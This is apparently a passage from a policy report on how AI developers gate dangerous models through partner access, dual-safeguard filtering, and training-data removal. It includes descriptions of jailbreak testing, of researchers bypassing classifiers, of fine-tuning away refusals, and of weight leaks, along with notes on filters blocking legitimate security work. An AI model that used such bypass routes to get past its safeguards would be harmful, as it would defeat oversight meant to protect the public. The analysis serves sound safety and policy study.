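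Labs could also fix the baseline by date, comparing each new model with the open-weight models of a year ago as well as with those of last month. On the simulated network, the imagined 14-step model would then still count as three steps ahead of GLM-5.2 after K3's release. The lab could see how much the whole series of releases had added, as well as how much the latest one had.

Both repairs still require judgement about where to set the fixed limit. If labs set different limits, the most permissive lab could still publish dangerous weights. A shared limit would require competitors to agree on one or a government to impose it. In the meantime, a lab that thinks a model is too dangerous to publish can still let selected organisations use it.

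## How does partner gating work, and who chooses the partners?

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, then its most capable family of models, to a small group of partners at the US government's request. It opened the models to the public 13 days later. In April, Anthropic had gated Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws.

### Hosted access or files

A developer can give partners hosted access or the model weights. It can monitor how partners use a hosted model and revoke their access, but if it shares the weights, it has to trust partners to keep them safe.

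GPT-5.6 was a hosted release. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered partners the models through its API and Codex, its programming tool. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reports that 20 partners had access through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. Mythos Preview appears to have been hosted too, since Anthropic keeps the weights of its leading models private.

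Partners received the model files for GPT-2 in 2019 and LLaMA in 2023. The few partners that tried running Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights in July 2026 probably did too. If one of them had leaked K3, the public would have got it a few days early. A leak would do much more harm to a developer that never intends to publish its weights.

| Model | What partners received | Who approved them | What followed |
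|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, larger versions (2019) | Files | OpenAI | OpenAI published the weights |
| LLaMA (2023) | Files | Meta | Someone leaked the weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Hosted access, apparently | Anthropic | Anthropic enlarged the group of partners |
| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | Hosted access | OpenAI, which gave the names to the US government | Public launch after 13 days |
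| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Probably files | Moonshot and Inferact | Moonshot published the weights |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Hosted access | OpenAI | Wider launch, with limits on hacking |

### GPT-5.6, from selection to public launch

OpenAI showed the government its plans and described the models' abilities before the launch. Officials asked it to begin with a small group of partners. OpenAI told officials who the partners were but did not tell the public, according to a Reuters report that TechCentral carried.

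It isn't clear how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with officials, whereas *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls them "government-approved organizations". OpenAI's Sam Altman complained on X about "the government picking the customers", which suggests that officials did more than receive the list.

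All the partners were based in the United States, but their overseas employees could also use the models, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. An American partner's German staff could therefore use the models even though a German company could not become a partner. This arrangement makes more sense if officials wanted partners they could easily contact and hold to account than if they wanted to keep the models away from foreigners.

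OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe how the company checked its partners' identities or what they had to sign. Toh and Jain propose a fuller procedure. Users of fairly capable models would have to register, prove their identity, accept rules of use and let the provider record what they do. Access to the most capable models would also require a legitimate need. Toh and Jain aim to make every use traceable to someone who can be held responsible for it.

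Once partners have access, the developer monitors them. Besides the usual refusals, filters and account reviews, OpenAI had a second check for riskier requests. For example, if an engineer at a partner asks GPT-5.6 for a working attack on a web browser flaw, a filter may flag the answer as the model writes it. OpenAI's system can then pause the answer while a larger model reviews the whole conversation. If the review finds a violation, the system withholds the answer.

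These checks sometimes block legitimate work, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. OpenAI said it wanted to learn from the preview whether legitimate users could still do their work, and planned to use their feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks.

A small preview is better suited to that purpose than to testing how well the safeguards resist criminals, because about 20 organisations known to OpenAI have little reason to attack its filters. OpenAI looked for weaknesses in other ways, including human testing and automated attacks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. These automated attacks searched for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get around a model's safeguards across many different requests.

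In the last step, the Department of Commerce approved the public launch after CAISI ran more tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* attributes this account to Axios, and Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* adds that the government had not publicly confirmed the approval. OpenAI first extended the preview to partners outside the United States, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, and opened the models to everyone on 9 July.

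There was no binding standard for such a launch, so outsiders can't tell what result would have kept the models closed. In tests OpenAI had published on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, its strongest model, Sol, found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety framework. It also gave its remaining uncertainty as a reason for a phased release, so the government's request was not the only reason.

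### The June order on government access

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, 24 days before the preview. In The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, he gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. It has three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides this with the help of a classified test of hacking ability.
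- If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government can work together to choose those partners, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

Under the order's wording, the 30-day review comes before the partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release (e.g. Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). Any time that the partners have the model to themselves is in addition to the 30 days, and the order does not limit it. The designation depends only on hacking ability, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

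The law firm Steptoe notes that the order doesn't define "trusted partners". A hospital or small software company that wants to become one therefore can't look up what it would have to prove. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, warns in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* that partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government.

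Government testing of models before release predated the order. CAISI had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. The order went further by giving officials a part in choosing who else gets a model early.

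### Is the arrangement voluntary?

On paper, review is voluntary. An unsigned early draft of the order would have made it mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware, but in the final order Trump stated that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or approval. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also denied that it was overseeing models and called such oversight government overreach.

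Critics on both sides of American politics doubt that developers are free to refuse. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order created an involuntary approval system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

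Their doubt comes mainly from what else the government can do to a developer. Two weeks before OpenAI's preview, it had used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. OpenAI would have known this when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests more cautiously that national security scrutiny and reputational damage could make participation close to mandatory.

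OpenAI agreed to the request and objected to it in the same announcement. It called the limited preview a short-term step and said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It also called the preview the quickest realistic way to reach the public while it helped officials work out a repeatable process for later models. The announcement doesn't show whether OpenAI could have refused. A company may accept a request because refusing would be illegal, or because it expects refusing to do it more harm than a two-week delay.

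According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but declined to release its contents. They showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

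The parts of the framework reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) limit which employees can use a model during the 30-day review and require secure storage and detailed records of access. These rules would suit either a copy of the weights held by the government or a model that stays on a locked-down server run by its developer. The difference matters because a government that holds the weights can leak them.

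The framework lets companies submit closed models for review but doesn't restrict open-weight models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. An American developer may therefore hold back a model for weeks while a Chinese lab publishes weights that anyone can use. The delay still makes sense as long as the American model is much better at hacking than the Chinese one, as the leading American models were when UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 in July.

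### Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic gated Mythos Preview almost two months before the June order. The company gave it to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before the technology became widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Tom's Hardware reports that the model found thousands of "zero-day" flaws (ones a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic later expanded the early-access programme, Project Glasswing.

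OpenAI gated GPT-6 Astra more briefly. It gave access to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised in its launch post to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had named Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI kept the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

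With Mythos Preview, Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public, including abilities unrelated to hacking. OpenAI planned to withhold all of Astra for only a few days, then restrict just its most dangerous uses. This burdens ordinary users much less, since a company that wants help with its accounts doesn't have to wait for browser makers to fix their software. But the public can then reach the same model through its filters. If someone bypasses the filters, restricting those uses to testers no longer protects much, a risk Anthropic avoided by giving the public no access to Mythos Preview.

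### How one leak opens gated weights

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for the files, and Meta approved applications case by case for non-commercial work. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, which let people download the models without applying.

Gated weights stay restricted only if every recipient protects them. Anyone who downloads a leaked copy can pass it on, and most of these people never signed an agreement with the developer. Meta could have cancelled the leaker's permission to use LLaMA, but the leaked copies would have remained.

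The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients has the same independent chance *p* of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking the model (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 recipients, 63% with 100, and more than 99% with 500. Real recipients vary, and a university laboratory with 30 students may be more likely to leak it than a bank's security team. But a programme large enough to be fair to researchers around the world would need very careful recipients to avoid a leak for long.

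An employee of a partner with hosted access might also share a password or sell access to a criminal group, but the developer can cancel the account once it notices. This is the main reason to give partners a dangerous model as a hosted service, even though they can learn less about it that way.

### Downloads for verified researchers

Some safety research needs the model weights, so there are proposals to give them to selected people despite the risk. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that developers let only credentialed researchers download models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Its examples are dbGaP, a US archive of genetic data, and UK Biobank, which holds health data on about half a million volunteers. Both vet researchers before giving them access and set security requirements for handling the data.

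Medical archives are a useful comparison for the checks, but less useful for the consequences of a leak. A leaked genetic record mainly harms the people it describes, while anyone with the hardware can use leaked weights against people unconnected with the research. A developer would therefore want stricter controls than a medical archive with a similar chance of leaks.

*Beyond the Binary* also proposes sandboxes, closed environments in which researchers can experiment with a model without downloading its weights. A researcher could, for instance, test whether retraining weakens the model's refusals, while the retrained copy stays in the sandbox. How well a sandbox can replace a download depends on what the host allows. If researchers can only send text and read answers, the sandbox offers no more than an API. Letting them also inspect the model's internal activity would support much more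 research, but the host would have to prevent them from extracting the weights.

Someone has to run and pay for these programmes, and the report says developers committed to openness should be ready to invest in the necessary monitoring and infrastructure. It also acknowledges that some future models may be too dangerous for any of its tiers, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

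Toh and Jain would allow gated downloads for some models below the frontier. They want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to set the access rules, which developers now mostly set themselves. This would reduce commercial pressure on the choice of recipients, but it would not by itself prevent political pressure, since a government can influence its own institute.

### A head start for which defenders?

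Gating gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can find them with the same model. How much time they get depends partly on how soon other labs build similar models. In June, less than three months after Anthropic gated Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks, while writing about a third as much text. OpenAI also gated Sol at first, and had filters in place when it opened access. K3 never completed the most serious kind of attack on that test, so Mythos Preview's partners probably had a longer head start over attackers who relied on downloadable models than over OpenAI.

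The head start helps only if the partners find flaws, fix them and persuade people to install the updates. A company that makes a widely used operating system is an especially valuable partner, because one fix can protect millions of customers who have no access to the model. A bank that searches only its own systems protects far fewer people.

This partly answers OpenAI's objection that the government's process keeps the best tools from "cyber defenders". OpenAI had a commercial reason to object because it wanted to sell the model widely, but it was right that 20 organisations are a tiny share of the world's defenders. The others benefit when the partners fix shared software. Those fixes don't help with programs that a defender wrote itself, such as a water company's control system, which may be full of old flaws that nobody else is looking for.

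Foreign defenders were particularly disadvantaged in the GPT-5.6 preview. A European software company could install an American partner's updates, but it could not use the model to check its own code until OpenAI widened access. The National asked the US State Department whether the administration's recent restrictions contradicted Pax Silica, an American effort to build a coalition of allies around AI. A representative replied that the United States could protect critical technologies and still keep its technological lead, which does not address foreign companies' lack of access.

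Small organisations may be excluded unintentionally, because a developer with 20 places will naturally think of its largest customers. Trump partly addressed this in his order by telling the Department of Homeland Security to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A rural hospital would still need staff or a contractor with the skills to use such a model.

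Small developers have a related complaint that is more about the rules than the models. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covers or where its thresholds lie. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. A large lab can plan its launch around a 30-day review, but a small one may not learn that its model is covered until after it has promised customers a date.

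Favouritism is the most serious objection when the government helps to choose. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that officials could use this power as a weapon. There is some reason to worry, since the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the company refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government that is fighting one developer in court has a motive to treat that developer's partners less generously than a rival's, though the dispute doesn't show that anyone misused the GPT-5.6 list.

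In *Locked Down*, Leicht calls the recent limits on access "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and attributes them to ordinary decisions by labs and hurried ones by officials. This is plausible for GPT-5.6, since officials asked for the preview before they had finished the framework that was supposed to govern such requests. But haste can also produce favouritism, because officials who have a few days to approve a list will tend to approve companies they already know.

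The problem would remain without the government's involvement, because the developer would then choose partners alone. It could favour its investors or best customers, and a competitor's security team would probably be told last. Public criteria would help whether or not the government is involved. For example, a developer could offer early access to anyone who maintains software with more than a certain number of users, and let those it turns down ask for a second opinion.

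Favouritism is hard to detect when a developer keeps its list of partners secret. There is a reasonable case for keeping the names private, since attackers might target organisations that have access to a powerful hacking model. The case is stronger when partners hold the model's weights, because the developer can't revoke stolen weights. With a hosted model like GPT-5.6, the developer can cancel a stolen login, and it could at least publish how many partners it has in each country and industry without telling attackers whom to target.

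## How does a dual-safeguard release work, and can it be done with open weights?

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. On 9 June it released its next model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 has extra filters that stop most advanced work on hacking and biology, and Mythos 5 has some of those filters switched off.

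A dual-safeguard release depends on filters that run on a server, so a developer that publishes weights has to change the model itself instead. It can do this by giving the public different weights than it gives its partners, or by keeping dangerous material out of training. Both can make an attacker's work harder, but they also take abilities away from honest users.

### One set of weights, two sets of filters

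According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models have the same underlying weights and therefore the same built-in refusals. Anthropic tested both on harmful requests in seven languages. Fable 5 gave a harmless response 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. The two behave differently only where Fable 5's additional classifiers apply. These are separate AI systems that check a conversation and control whether the main model can answer.

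Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to distil the model, and work that would speed up development of rival frontier models. The cybersecurity check has two stages. In every conversation, a probe checks the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. If the probe flags something, the conversation goes to a second language model, which decides whether to block it.

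Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 for a working attack on a flaw in the Firefox browser. In Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the engineer about the switch. Software that uses the API receives a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set it to fall back to Opus. If a partner sends the same request to Mythos 5, the model will probably try to write the attack.

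In a test on known Firefox flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic treats Fable 5's hacking ability as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, because the classifiers triggered consistently across Fable 5's hacking tests. As long as the classifiers keep working, a member of the public using Fable 5 would therefore succeed about a tenth as often as a partner using Mythos 5, even though the two models have the same weights.

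Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. That figure is an average across all users, including people who only want help with spreadsheets, so a security team could trigger the filters many times a day without changing the figure much.

### What the public version blocks

Anthropic later explained how the classifiers should sort requests about cybersecurity.

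| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust |
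| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

"Dual use" means that a skill serves both attackers and defenders. If a bank hires a consultant to break into its network, the consultant needs much the same help as a thief. The classifier receives the request but usually can't check whether the bank authorized the break-in.

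Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests in the low-risk category, which it calls a safety margin. If the filter blocked only clearly dangerous requests, a small mistake would let one through. With the margin, someone who finds a small gap in the filter mostly gains access to fairly harmless requests. The margin also causes more refusals for honest users, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The biology filter was even less selective, since at launch it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

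Anthropic changed which searches it blocks in the next version. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, these two models also share identical weights, but Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software. This distinction is sensible because defenders normally have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the compiled version, though attackers can read open-source code too.

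### How well the filters hold

In ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. Nobody was trying to get around the filters in those runs. Anthropic also built an automated attacker from an older Claude model that it had trained not to refuse. The attacker had up to 400 turns for each short hacking task and could rewind the conversation whenever a filter stopped it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

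A public competition with prizes drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. It produced two jailbreaks that worked on a single task and no universal ones. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar filters, couldn't automate their attacks through an API and couldn't rewind.

UK AISI got further against the final safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers could get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of an attack. By the launch, they had not got it to complete long attacks reliably, but they were still trying.

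Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and relies on monitoring to catch what gets through. That standard is reasonable for a service whose operator can notice an attack and change the classifiers, but it would be a poor one for a downloaded file, which an attacker can work on privately for years.

### Who gets the less restricted version

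At first, only partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview, could use Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to add partners in consultation with the US government. It also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity ones, since vaccine researchers, for example, don't need help attacking browsers. A server can apply a different combination of filters to each account, so the public and partner versions are two of several possible settings.

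Security teams outside Glasswing can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Each organisation applies once, giving details of itself and the applicant, describing its security work and attesting that it has the security controls for the level of access it wants. Its approval doesn't cover other organisations that its members belong to. Independent researchers can apply too, but Anthropic offers them only the Defense level. Anthropic also requires a government-issued photo ID from individuals.

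In August, SecurityWeek reported that the programme gave vetted organisations reduced safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet, with access to the stronger Mythos-class models to follow. On 1 September, Anthropic was still promising to lift Mythos 5.1's cybersecurity filters through the programme "in the near future". A separate verification programme for life scientists already covered Mythos 5.1.

These checks establish who the applicants are and what they promise, but not what an employee will do a year later. Anthropic therefore also keeps all traffic to both versions for 30 days to look for misuse. The checks have to take place outside the conversation because the model is a poor judge of permission. Without vetting, a thief might get help just by claiming that the bank had agreed. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily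 than Claude Opus 5 did.

Anthropic also gave many more defenders some of the benefit without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), posted on 21 August, announced that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. By September, all customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could use the product, which then ran on Mythos 5.1. They get the model's findings but can't ask it to carry out an attack. A dishonest customer could still scan somebody else's open-source program and keep the results, but would have to do more of the remaining work itself.

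### The order of 12 June

The first pair of models had been out for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

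The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that this was routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 and its own small model Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

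Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but its claim is fairly easy to check, since anyone with the report could give the same task to the other models. If the claim is right, the bypass added very little to what attackers could already do. It still showed that the filters had a gap, and officials may have worried about what else the gap would let through.

Mythos 5, the less restricted version, came back first. On 26 June, 14 days after the order, the government approved its return to some US organisations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes these organisations as a select group approved by the government. The Commerce Department ended the export controls on 30 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. As of 30 June, Anthropic was still working with officials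 to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

This order of return makes sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about the filters. They could approve a short list of American organisations by name, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable 5.

The suspension shows how a problem with one version of a model can get both versions suspended. Amazon's researchers had found a way past the filters on Fable 5, the public version. Mythos 5, the partner version, had no such filters, so the bypass gave its partners nothing new, but they lost access too. Officials were probably thinking about the model underlying both versions. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's filters would effectively have Mythos 5, so doubts about those filters raise doubts about who can use Mythos 5's abilities.

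One case can't show how often this will happen. Anthropic could technically have switched off Fable 5 alone, but the order's wording prevented this. A government could also name two unrelated models in one order. Still, older, separate models gave some protection. Glasswing partners presumably still had Mythos Preview, because the order didn't cover it, and the public still had Opus 4.8.

Anthropic could at least comply within hours and then repair the filter for every user at once. Before Fable 5 returned, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. However, the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

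### Why the filters can't travel with the files

If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5, it would be publishing Mythos 5, because the two models have the same weights and Fable 5's extra classifiers are separate from them.

Anthropic could put the classifiers in the same download, but an attacker would not run them. The probe has to read the model's activations, and whoever runs the model decides whether to allow that. The model would also have no fallback to Opus 4.8 unless the user set one up.

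A company that hosts an open-weight model can still offer its own customers two versions, for example by putting strict filters on its public API and lifting them for hospitals' security teams. This could help the hospitals, but attackers can avoid the filters by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

Stealing a hosted model's weights would have much the same effect as publishing them. Anthropic acknowledges that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. A hosted dual-safeguard release therefore depends on keeping the weights secure, which is impossible in an open-weight release because anyone, including such a state, can download them.

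### Different weights for each audience

A developer of open models can imitate the hosted design by training two models, publishing the less dangerous one and giving the other to vetted partners. Mistral has done something like this. Anyone can download Mistral Large 4, while partners get a version for penetration testing, the authorised attacks that security companies carry out to find their clients' weaknesses.

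How much this protects the public depends on how the two models differ. If the partner version is just the public one with fewer refusals, many people can make their own by fine-tuning. Mistral's vetting of its partners would then keep little from attackers, though the partner version would still save security companies some trouble.

If Mistral has taught the partner version skills that Large 4 lacks, an attacker can't get those skills by removing Large 4's refusals. The attacker would need suitable training data, enough computing power and some expertise to train them in. This barrier also makes the partner version more worth stealing, a danger Mistral can limit by hosting that version itself.

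The public model also has to be weak enough for the separation to matter. Large 4's high Cybench score, which Mistral reported itself, suggests that the version anyone can download is already good at hacking challenges.

Two models cost more to train, test and maintain than one, but they are easier to separate in an emergency. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been different models, the government would have had a clearer reason to suspend one and leave the other alone.

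### Removing dangerous knowledge: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. On Moonshot's own cybersecurity test, K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the problems, compared with 90.5% for a checkpoint without the protective measures. The share of unsolved problems therefore doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%.

The same result can sound small. K3.1 Pro solved about nine problems for every ten that the other checkpoint solved. Which description is more useful depends on what an attacker is trying to do. Someone who needs to solve one problem of average difficulty will usually still succeed. In a long attack, where every step has to work, the losses multiply. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model gets through each one as often as it solved the test problems. Its chance of completing the attack is then

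- without the measures: 0.905¹⁰ ≈ 37%
- with the measures: 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 12%

That would be a large reduction, but attackers can often retry a step. With two independent attempts at each step, the chances rise to about 91% and 69%, and the measures matter much less. In practice, a model that fails once will often fail again, so the benefit probably lies between these two cases. The calculation also assumes that the steps of a real attack resemble Moonshot's problems, which may be wrong.

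Comparing two checkpoints is a good way to measure this because it isolates the effect of the measures better than a comparison with another company's model would. However, Moonshot designed and ran the test itself. Outsiders can download K3.1 Pro and give it other tests, but they would also need the second checkpoint to repeat the comparison.

The measures made K3.1 Pro less capable than it would otherwise have been, but the model people downloaded in November still outperformed its predecessor, K3, which Moonshot had published in July. Marginal risk depends more on the comparison with K3 than on the comparison with a checkpoint that attackers never had.

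The score also doesn't measure how well the model would perform after retraining. An attacker could collect public material on hacking and train the model on it. This might not help much, since extra hacking practice barely improved gpt-oss. But K3.1 Pro is much more capable and may need only the missing facts. A worst-case fine-tuning study of K3.1 Pro would help settle this.

Alibaba and Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, have taken comparable measures to limit their models' abilities. If several leading developers do this, attackers will have fewer good alternatives, but they can still choose the strongest downloadable model from a company that doesn't. In that case, the careful companies will mainly have made their own products worse at security work. To judge how much each company has achieved, outsiders would need a comparison like Moonshot's, preferably on a shared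 test.

### What the safeguards cost defenders

Hugging Face had to investigate a security incident of its own in July 2026. It reported that guarded models refused much of the analysis.

An analyst investigating a break-in may give a model the intruder's commands, stolen passwords and a malicious program, and ask what each one was for. A filter can wrongly flag this request as an attack in progress.

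Anthropic's categories for Fable 5 draw a fine distinction between taking malware apart to understand it, a benign use that the classifiers should allow, and debugging it, which is prohibited. If an analyst asks what a malicious program does, Fable 5 should answer. If the program crashes on the analyst's test machine and they ask how to get it running so they can watch it, the request is arguably prohibited. Incident response involves both kinds of question, often about the same file and within a few minutes.

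Anthropic has reduced the problem somewhat. Fable 5.1's classifiers trigger less often than Fable 5's on incident response, containment and fixing known flaws, though they still block more defensive coding than Opus 5's do. When Fable 5.1 blocks a request, a weaker model usually answers, so the user still gets some help. Verified access can help more, but an organization that hasn't arranged it beforehand, such as a small charity, will have to prove its identity during the attack.

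A downloaded model avoids much of this, because the organisation can train away the model's refusals in advance and never has to send the evidence outside.

If a developer removes dangerous knowledge from open weights, defenders lose it too. A defender who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the same weakened model as an attacker, and no verification programme can restore what Moonshot left out of its training. Anthropic can lift a filter for a hospital it has checked, but Moonshot would have to give the hospital different weights, perhaps the checkpoint that solved 90.5% of the problems, and trust it to keep them from leaking.

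## What can outsiders check under each strategy?

A hospital that wants an AI model for security work can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, if it can get the hardware. For Claude Mythos 5, it has to rely on Anthropic's account unless Anthropic accepts it as a partner. The same applies to journalists, academics and foreign regulators. Once weights are published, outsiders can check many of the developer's claims without its help, but by then the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Under partner gating, the developer can still withdraw the model, but outsiders see little of the evidence that might justify withdrawing it.

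| What outsiders want to know | API-only period | After the weights are public | Partner gating | Dual-safeguard release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model as capable as claimed? | Anyone with an account can rerun public tests | Anyone with the hardware can rerun them on the files | Only partners and invited testers can check | Anyone can test the public version, but only vetted users can test the other |
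| Are the safety results right? | Outsiders can test the model with its filters on | They can also test it without filters and after retraining | They depend on the developer or a government | They can attack the public filters, but can't easily measure what those filters hide |
| Has the model changed? | They may notice different behaviour, but not its cause | They can compare the files exactly | They can't tell | They may notice different behaviour in the public version |
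| Has anyone misused it? | The developer has the logs | Nobody has complete records | The developer has the logs, and partners may know more | The developer has the logs for both versions |

Academics gain the most when the weights come out. Researchers can then compare a developer's claims with the model's actual behaviour, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Researchers can also study the model's internal activity and attack it with the same public tools a criminal would use. A journalist rarely has the hardware for this and will mostly report what academics and testing companies find. A foreign regulator can run the model in its own building, without showing the developer its test questions.

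### Capability claims and unannounced changes

Capability is the easiest thing to check through an API. Outsiders mostly need only an account to check test scores. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, wrote on 23 July that nobody could fully assess many of Moonshot's performance claims for K3 until the weights came out. That is too pessimistic about test scores but fair for claims about the model's design. For example, The Decoder reports Moonshot's claim that K3's architecture delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of computing. An engineer with the weights can measure how much computing K3 needs to answer a question, but not how much Moonshot used to train it. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, adds that the company has not disclosed its training chips.

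Outsiders also need to know how a developer obtained its scores. According to the Kimi K3 model card, Moonshot ran K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with its own coding tool and reported each rival's best score with any tool. Because Moonshot disclosed this, an academic can rerun K3 with other tools and see how much its score depends on the tool.

It is much harder to tell whether a developer has changed the model behind an API. Suppose a journalist gives a model the same 100 questions every week and it gets about 30% right. The score will vary by several points through chance alone. If the results of each run are independent, two runs have to differ by about 13 points before the journalist can be 95% confident that something has changed:

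1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.127

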